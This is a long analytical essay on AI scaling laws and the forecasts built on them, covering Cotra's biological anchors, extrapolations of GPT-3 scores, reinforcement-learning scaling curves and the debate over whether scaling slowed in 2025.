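Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that loss falls as a power law in compute. Evidence that the loss stops falling would refute it, but they consider it uninteresting because people care about scaling for what models can do. The strong version holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unpredictably as the loss falls. They argue that no result can refute this version because it does not predict which abilities will emerge or when. If a model lacks an ability, a defender can always say that a larger one will have it.

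Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the strong version to an argument about compression. A model cannot memorize all its training text, so it has to learn regularities that produced the text to predict new text well. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that some evidence supports this. For example, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello forms an internal representation of the board that affects its choice of moves. But they think the general claim still needs testing, and even if it is true, we could not use it to predict which abilities will appear or when.

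This is a fair criticism of anyone who says only that bigger models will bring surprising new powers, but it does not apply to the forecasts in the studies above. They claim that with a given dataset and training method, scores on a named test will follow a particular curve. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and the predictions by Krajewski and colleagues could have been wrong, and the 28 irregular tasks show that such claims do fail. A version of the hypothesis between the weak and the strong is therefore testable and matters in practice. It is much more modest than the strong version because it requires an existing test on which small models have already made some progress.

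The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also ask what the tests measure. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists take this as evidence that the tests measure a shared ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that language models' scores lack the pattern of correlations found in people, and they call reports that GPT-4 has an IQ of 150 effectively meaningless. They recommend that researchers state in advance which abilities they expect to find and measure each one in several ways.

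A model might do well on a maths test because the problems were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and found no clear sign of it. That makes the scores more credible as measures of performance on competition problems, but we can't tell from a scaling curve for those scores whether the same models can do other mathematical work.

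## Forecasts over years made from early trends

A forecast for a given year extends a scaling law further when compute grows faster. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1/log₁₀(g) years to grow by one order of magnitude.

| Yearly growth in compute | Years per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 7.0 |
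| 10-fold | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Bengio and colleagues report that compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a ten-year forecast extends the compute law by seven orders of magnitude, nearly as many as the eight over which Kaplan and colleagues fitted it. The forecast can be wrong because the curve is wrong, or because compute grows faster or slower than assumed. Forecasts from 2020 can now be checked for both kinds of error.

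### The biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she defines transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

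No scaling law gives the loss at which that would happen. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore used biology to estimate the compute required. Her anchors were the computation performed over evolution, the computation in one human lifetime, the computing power of the brain and the amount of information in the genome. For the brain anchor, she started with a model about as large as the brain and used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate how much training data it would need. This estimate depends on how much experience counts as one data point. For a language model this is about a second, but for a task whose result takes years to appear it could be years, so she included versions with short, medium and long data points.

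Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she gave the anchors 90% of the weight between them and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

S × P × A ≥ R

where S is the number of dollars a developer will spend on the largest training run, P is the FLOP that a dollar buys, A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, and R is the compute required with 2020 methods. The left-hand side is effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods twice as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 2 × 10^26.

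Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons for her inputs at length:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, $100 billion in 2040, then up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Technology companies' cash and borrowing power, and the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects |
| Hardware | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | Past prices, plus a chance of new kinds of chip |
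| Algorithms | Compute required halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Measured progress on image recognition, slowed down by judgement |

With her best guess for every input, the model gave an 8% chance that the compute would be attainable by 2030 and a 46% chance by 2050. Her overall median estimate was 2050.

### How Cotra's inputs fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, calls the report prescient about almost everything except the date, which the post judges to be about twenty years too late. That judgment compares one forecast with newer forecasts. Nobody has built AI that multiplies economic growth by ten, so the date hasn't been tested yet, but the forecast's inputs have.

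The report assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. With a doubling every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and a billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26. This five-year forecast is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

The forecast's accuracy was partly luck, because two errors cancelled. Cotra concludes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her 2020 figure for compute per dollar was nearly ten times too low. She had priced an outgoing chip when a better one was about to appear, ignored the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that developers used less of each chip's capacity than they soon did. Her corrected figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price Grok 4's compute would cost about $130 million, so she probably also expected too much spending on a single run.

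Forecasts of effective compute were too low mainly because forecasters underestimated progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox compared forecasts with data from Epoch AI. One was an extension of Cotra's model, written by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, that allows for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in actual compute with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The forecasters had assumed an algorithmic gain of only about 1.3-fold, and this underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

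If transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 had, reaching that level would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image models from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet, which won an image-recognition competition in 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize for a task nobody has achieved yet. Her argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

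An error in a starting level affects a forecast much less than an error in a growth rate, because a wrong growth rate adds to the error every year. The tenfold mistake about hardware prices shifts the date by less than two years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

Hadshar moved the median even further, from 2050 to about 2090, by putting superforecasters' 2022 predictions into Cotra's model without changing R. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting contests. They expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, where Cotra had used 2.5 years for both. Their prediction of $35 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 had already proved too low by 2023.

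### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Most of the change came from R. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she argues that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the remaining capabilities. Programming also seemed learnable from short tasks, which need less compute per data point. Both revisions changed the target of the forecast, and no measurement of loss could have prompted them.

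The Chinchilla result, by contrast, corrected the curve. Cotra's report assumed, largely from the 2020 fits, that training data should grow as N^0.8, where N is model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to N. A model a thousand times larger therefore needs about four times as much data and compute as the earlier exponent implied. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, this delays the forecast by about a year.

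One reader objected that the old recipe still works, so discovering a better one can hardly make AI arrive later. The forecast moved later because Cotra held model size fixed. A forecaster who holds the target loss fixed gets an earlier date from the same discovery. I think the objection is a fair criticism of the anchor, because nobody knows that transformative AI has to be the size of a brain.

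She did not revise the measured rate of algorithmic progress, although another reader mentioned newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted Cotra's anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method has appeared. The blogger Nostalgebraist correctly argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two shaky numbers, though he worried most about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra treated the growth rates as fixed numbers instead of giving each a range, which made the final probabilities too confident.

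Karnofsky defends the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Although he agrees with most of the individual criticisms, he still finds the method useful for setting limits. But Hobbhahn's point applies equally to limits, because they also require a realistic estimate of the uncertainty in the growth rates.

### Extrapolating GPT-3's test scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden started from test scores rather than biology. He took the results that Brown and colleagues had published for eight sizes of GPT-3 and rescaled each benchmark to remove the effect of guessing. He then plotted the scores against loss, extended the trends, and used the 2020 scaling laws to convert loss into compute. Most benchmarks improved smoothly and at a similar pace, with arithmetic among the exceptions.

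He later endorsed the summary that, if progress continued as before, about 10^27 FLOP might bring a model's errors down to the level of paid online workers on the benchmarks most like predicting the next word. That is 3.5 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. Training compute would take five years to grow that much at fivefold growth a year, and nearly six at fourfold. Grok 4 used about half of the 10^27 FLOP in 2025, so the growth rates in use today would have predicted well when training runs would approach that amount.

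The forecast's weak point was its conversion from loss to compute. A commenter on Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) overlaid graphs from the Chinchilla paper and estimated by eye that results which would have taken 10^27 FLOP under the 2020 recipe now needed only 10^25. If compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals almost three years of growth. The forecast was therefore probably too pessimistic about compute, but it is hard to say by how much, because the 2020 laws lack the 2022 formula's floor and the two teams may have measured loss on different text, so losses from the two papers can't be compared directly.

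Later work gives the general approach some support. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve across 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Lourie and colleagues found individual tasks much less regular than these broad averages.

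### A forecast of prohibitive costs

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, expected the cost of compute to stop progress unless methods became much more efficient. They examined 1,058 papers in five areas, including image recognition and translation, and fitted

compute = performance^α

where performance is the reciprocal of the error rate. For ImageNet, α was about 9 when they measured the operations in one pass through the network, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.9. It was about 14 when they measured the hardware used for training. Their theoretical argument gives a minimum of 4.

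The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%, from a model that cost roughly $1 million to train. Reaching 5% means improving performance 2.3-fold, and the cost depends enormously on α:

| α | Increase in compute | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28-fold | $28 million |
| 7 | 340-fold | $340 million |
| 9 | 1,800-fold | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | 116,000-fold | $116 billion |

The paper's published projection of about $100 billion matches the last row. The paper also gives a projection of $10^19 from an exponential curve that fitted the data roughly as well. For an error of 1%, the two projections were $10^20 and $10^112, respectively.

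The points on this curve come from different research groups using different methods, whereas Kaplan and colleagues trained one family of models in one way. The slope therefore does not show what would happen if someone scaled up one good method. In the ImageNet fit with α near 9, compute also explained only 43% of the variation in performance.

The $100 billion estimate also depends on the price of compute. Reaching 5% error takes about 10^28 FLOP in this projection, so the estimate assumes 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the same figure that Cotra later found to be nearly ten times too low. At her corrected price for 2025, the cost falls to about $2.6 billion. The compute required is about 20 times what was used to train Grok 4, an increase that takes a little under two years if compute grows fivefold each year. Companies might pay that much for a general-purpose model, though few would for a better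 ImageNet score.

For object detection, however, Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting the error from 46.7% to 30% would take 10^32 FLOP. That much compute would cost about $26 trillion even at the corrected price, so the projection still implies that the old methods could not reach 30% error.

Thompson and colleagues warned that progress was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". Yet the compute in the largest runs grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, though this was slower than the tenfold yearly growth they reported for 2012 to 2019. They underestimated how much companies would pay for language models. But their central claim was conditional on the methods staying the same. They did not expect anyone to spend the projected sums on the old methods and said that researchers would need more efficient ones, so a developer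 who reached 5% with a better method would not have proved them wrong.

### Why a year is worth more than its compute

Methods improve each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The figures below give each estimate in the same units, along with the total improvement if that rate held for ten years.

| Source of the estimate | Time to halve the compute needed | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
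| Cotra's 2020 forecast | 2 to 3.5 years | 7-fold to 32-fold |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for ImageNet | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, matching AlexNet | 16 months | 180-fold |
| Thompson and colleagues, time trend on ImageNet | 11 months | 2,200-fold |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 10,000-fold |
| Epoch AI data in Crox's comparison, 2025 | 7.6 months | 59,000-fold |

Part of the spread arises because researchers and forecasters ask different questions. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute a modern model needs to match an old result, whereas a forecaster wants to know how much improved methods will help with the next result. Thompson and colleagues suspected that algorithmic gains might be smaller at the cutting edge, and that finding them might itself take more compute. Astral Codex Ten takes the opposite view, citing later research in which measured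 progress varied tenfold between tasks. Hard tasks leave more room for savings than easy ones, where researchers have already found most of them.

The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the run. If the method only lowers the constant K in L = E + K·C^(−κ), it saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If it raises κ, that fraction grows with the size of the run, and a measurement on small models will understate it. A method that helps small models but lowers κ will save a smaller fraction in larger runs.

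Chinchilla is a convenient example because allocating compute better is a form of algorithmic progress. Using Epoch AI's refit of the 2022 formula, the next table compares the compute spent under the 2020 allocation rule with the compute needed to reach the same loss under the best allocation.

| Compute under the 2020 rule (FLOP) | Saving from the best division |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.4-fold |
| 10^23 | about 4-fold |
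| 10^25 | about 17-fold |
| 10^27 | about 90-fold |

No single number describes the gain from this discovery, because it depends on the scale at which the two rules are compared. At 10^21 FLOP, a laboratory would have reported a modest improvement. The last row is close to the hundredfold saving that Finnveden's commenter estimated by eye, but it relies on a formula that Videau and colleagues dispute at very large scales. The savings in practice were also smaller, because developers never followed the 2020 rule exactly.

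Effective compute hides this problem because it expresses every improvement as one multiplier. The multiplier is useful over a few years if the tasks and the size of training runs stay similar. Over ten years, it may combine gains that apply only to small models, to one type of data or to one test.

### Money, chips, power and text

If developers cannot afford to train a larger model, a forecast based on a scaling law can miss its date even though the law may still be accurate, because there is no new measurement to test it. The fit has failed if they do train the model and its loss is well above the curve. A slowdown in AI progress is therefore little evidence about a scaling law until someone checks how much compute developers actually used.

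Money is probably the easiest limit to calculate. If compute grows fivefold a year and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, spending on the largest run has to rise 3.8-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion, spending would reach 1% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States', in a little over four years. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, compute grows about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes seven and a half years instead of 1.4.

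Cotra's forecast reached its ceiling much later because she assumed slower growth in spending. She also thought the boom would be hard to sustain into the 2040s or 2050s without transformative AI. Faster growth makes early forecasts come true sooner, but it also reaches the ceiling sooner.

Chips have to become cheaper to delay that point, and Hadshar quotes Cotra calling hardware prices her least robust forecast. Several of the improvements Cotra listed can happen only once. She expected about a sixfold gain from designing chips specifically for deep learning, including a factor of about two from using less precise numbers. Further gains might need something like optical computing, which uses light instead of electrical signals. Developers can also run the same chips for longer, a source of growth that Cotra and Davidson left out, but the superforecasters broadly agreed that runs of more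 than a few months are unwise.

Much past growth in compute came from buying more machines. Thompson and colleagues note that AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days in 2012, while a leading image model of 2019 used about 1,000 of Google's specialized chips for six days. Adding machines raises the cost roughly in proportion to the compute.

Demand for electricity also grows with computation, unless each operation takes less energy. The same paper estimates that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would emit about 10^10 pounds of CO2, compared with 10^6 for the best model of 2020. More efficient chips and cleaner electricity would lower that figure, but ever larger data centres would still have to be connected to a power supply. Bengio and colleagues consider the current pace feasible until about 2030, and a forecast for 2035 runs past that year.

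If compute grows fivefold each year, the Chinchilla rule calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year, or ten times as much every three years. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* cited Nostalgebraist's estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would use all of them. Grok 4's compute is roughly 160 times that, and would call for about 41 trillion tokens.

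The apparent shortage did not stop compute from growing, possibly for several reasons. The estimate left out private text and transcripts of audio and video. Developers can also train a larger model on less text than the rule recommends, though this takes more compute for the same performance, or use part of their compute for training other than text prediction, as they increasingly did after 2024. These choices ease the shortage but take the model further from the conditions under which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curve.

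## GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning and inference compute

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that some OpenAI staff were disappointed with Orion, the model meant to follow GPT-4. Its sources said Orion improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be reliably better at writing code. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic a few days later, and many commentators concluded that scaling had stopped working.

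OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. The company published these scores alongside those of o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason at length before answering:

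| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, by a wide margin on factual knowledge. But on maths it scored far below a model that cost a small fraction as much to use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API that July.

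### What a tenfold run should have delivered

In a video that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they had aimed for about ten times GPT-4's effective compute. If GPT-4 took 70 times the compute of GPT-3, as Ord estimates, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of 0.09 nats for the drop in loss between those two models, and only 0.03 for a further tenfold increase. The formula's constants come from DeepMind's text, not OpenAI's, so the absolute values mean little, but comparing the two drops is still useful. If anything, the comparison understates how much larger the first drop was, because GPT-3 trained on too little text and its real loss was higher than the formula assumes.

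So even a run that matched its scaling law exactly would have improved loss by less than a third as much as the previous step. That would have disappointed people who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The disappointment could also have come from a training run that did worse than its scaling curve predicted. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for its next model, and that each had run into new problems and fallen short of the researchers' hopes. Missing the predicted result would not by itself show that the scaling law had changed, because faulty software or poor data could also be the cause.

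OpenAI has not published a plot for GPT-4.5 like the one it published for GPT-4, which compared forecast and actual loss on the same held-out text. Such a plot would settle whether GPT-4.5's loss matched the forecast. In the April video, the team said that loss had continued to fall predictably with scale. They were in a position to know, but nobody outside the company can check. The release did test whether people would pay for a much larger model without long reasoning, and few were willing to at that price.

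### GPT-5 was probably not a larger run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, calls the launch disappointing and says it revived talk of AI progress hitting a wall, because GPT-5 scored only marginally better than its predecessor.

Epoch AI argued that September that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. New methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, had begun to give larger gains per dollar than a bigger pretraining run. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more compute, time and practice problems than OpenAI had, and competitors were releasing models quickly. It therefore made sense to use a smaller model and spend more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise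 again with GPT-6, once developers had exhausted the cheap gains.

It is plausible that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for either model. If so, GPT-5 shows that a better method can produce a better product with less pretraining compute. That makes pretraining compute alone a less reliable basis for forecasting capability, but it provides no evidence about whether the scaling law for loss holds at the largest pretraining runs.

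Landymore adds that Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith that November. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and later training and wrote that he saw no walls ahead, but Google did not publish Gemini 3's loss either.

### Two new horizontal axes

OpenAI had introduced the new approach in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute, the computation used to produce each answer. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both.

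Inference-scaling charts plot accuracy on an ordinary vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal one, whereas the 2020 plots used logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line on these newer charts therefore means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor. In *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord argues that such charts look like steady progress but show poor scaling, of the kind that brute-force search produces. This exponential growth is steeper than a power law, even Ord's, in which compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

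ARC Prize, which runs a test of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, reported in December 2024 that o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. That is a gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord found little evidence in the charts that o3 was better than o1 at a given cost, rather than just using more compute.

Ord is right that a log-x chart obscures how quickly the required compute grows, but how bad the scaling looks also depends on the vertical axis. Between the same two o3 results, the error rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. If the error followed a power law, its exponent would be about 0.13, not far below the exponents for reducible loss in the 2022 fits. Two points are not enough to determine whether the error follows a power law or the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A test score also has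 to stay between 0 and 100%, so a straight line on a log-x chart can only be the middle of a longer curve. Krajewski and colleagues' law for task scores produces a straight stretch of this kind from an ordinary power law.

Ord's exponential describes how cost rises with score for a single model at a given time, and the curve can shift with newer models. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same test for under $12 a problem, compared with an estimated $4,500 for the expensive o3 run a year earlier.

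A developer also pays for training only once and can spread the expense over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. If an answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. That may be a good price for a proof or the discovery of a security flaw, but far too much for an email.

### How much reinforcement learning can still grow

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. On his reading, raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute, but 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning. He concludes that most of the benefit of this training comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which requires more inference compute for each answer.

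His other argument is that the recent growth cannot be repeated. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could multiply it many times before anyone noticed the cost. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give figures that illustrate this. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. This was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that starting point the total grows as follows:

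| Increase in reinforcement learning | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 37-fold |

The first tenfold increase is almost free, and the third costs nearly as much as a tenfold increase in everything. Developers have already used up a good part of the cheap range. Khatri and colleagues say that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar leap from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI's own chart at the launch of Grok 4 put reinforcement learning on a par with pretraining. (If so, only about half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 belongs on the horizontal axis of a pretraining law.)

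The argument about the budget seems stronger than the one about slopes. The slopes come from two charts of one early model, the charts have no units on their horizontal axes, and the methods have changed since.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the first large public study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted

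R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting level. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted a curve to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The curve predicts that the model would get at most 64.5% of its attempts right, however long this training continued.

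The functional form mattered a great deal, as it did for pretraining. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. The two equations become the same at high compute, so a power law works if the fit uses only the later part of the run, but a forecast is of little use once those measurements are available.

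The fitted value of B in that run was 1.70, which makes for a very abrupt curve by the standards of pretraining:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |

Nearly all the gain falls within two orders of magnitude of compute. Near the ceiling, ten times the compute removes 98% of the remaining gap, whereas in the 2022 fits it removes about a third of the reducible loss. This difference in steepness partly reflects what each curve tracks. Each point on a pretraining compute curve is a separate model, larger than the last and trained on more text. The curve from Khatri and colleagues follows one model of fixed size as it trains repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 problems. A model of fixed size also levels off in pretraining.

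The ceiling therefore depends on the setup, and several changes tested in the same study raised it. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers lifted the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised it, though both slowed progress at first. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That result bears on the argument about pretraining because it suggests that a bigger pretrained model still helps at the next stage.

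Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look best in short runs can have lower ceilings than methods that start slowly. They could identify the better methods by fitting curves to the early part of each run. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and three repetitions gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

The curve does not necessarily hold for other tests. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose steadily in the longest run, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on the held-back problems kept improving.

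### Straight line or S-curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-shaped curve against the straight line of the log-x charts. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and another on maths and code. They fitted both equations to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

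Both curves fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable within the fitted range, separating only beyond it. The copy trained on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first 200 steps.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why the fits agree so well. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning changes how likely a language model is to use each of the strategies already available to it. They prove that either equation closely approximates this process over a limited range, so a good fit over such a range is expected of both and is not evidence for either. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer the line without a ceiling, and Meta reported such log-linear gains for its 2026 model, Muse Spark.

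The predictions were reliable for maths and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning.

The vertical axis also leaves out information, because the usual score counts success on a single attempt. On many maths tests, the trained models did better than the original on one attempt but solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 attempts. Training had made them more reliable at what they could already do, but less likely to find a rare solution. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, maths training raised the Qwen model's score both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and on 1,024, from 34% to 51%. A curve for single attempts cannot distinguish these cases, although they imply different things about how far the training can go.

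All of this evidence covers a short distance compared with the pretraining fits:

| Curve | Range of the fit (orders of magnitude) | Distance extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 compute law, extended to GPT-3 | 8 | 2 |
| OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss | about 6 | 4 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | about 1 | 0.45 |
| Cheng and colleagues | first 200 training steps | just under 0.3 |

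The largest of the reinforcement-learning extensions, for Llama 4 Scout, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of about 2.8. The increase from o1 to o3 was more than tenfold. Developers have already scaled up further in one product generation than either study tested, and a forecast over several years would have to cover a much larger increase.

### Measured capability kept rising

While people argued about walls, scores on tests kept going up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model with capability c scores about

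1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

on a benchmark with difficulty d and steepness a, and it estimates all these values together. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody gave them the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The rise sped up at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models. On this measure, at least, progress did not slow in the years when Orion and GPT-5 disappointed people.

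The index shows a trend over time, and the methods used to build the models kept changing, so its rise does not by itself confirm scaling laws. Suppose that the index rises by 15 points a year and that training compute grows fivefold each year. If compute explains the whole rise, each order of magnitude is worth about 21 points. If better methods also contribute the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute each year, each order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 13 points. The index fits both accounts equally well. GPT-5 also scores above GPT-4.5, although it used less training compute if Epoch AI's estimates are right.

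The index does not test the pretraining law. Reinforcement learning could keep the index rising even if the law failed, and the index could flatten while the law held if developers chose to train smaller models or if lower loss no longer improved test scores. Testing the law requires comparing the losses of pretrained models of increasing size on the same text, and the companies that train the largest models no longer publish those losses.

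Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes rapid improvement in language, reasoning, coding and maths during 2025, but notes that the tests are becoming too easy for the models and that people increasingly question how reliable the tests are.

### The disagreement in 2026

Sara Hooker, who led research at the company Cohere and now runs the start-up Adaption Labs, has made the most direct case against scaling. In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Part of her evidence is that small recent models beat much larger, older ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, from 2023, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

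The example is weaker than it looks because Falcon used only about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. At about 19 tokens per parameter, Falcon was also close to the Chinchilla ratio, so a poor split of compute between parameters and tokens does not explain why it lost. The comparison shows that a year of better data and methods can be worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, which is a good reason not to forecast from compute alone. It does not show that more compute would have failed to improve either model.

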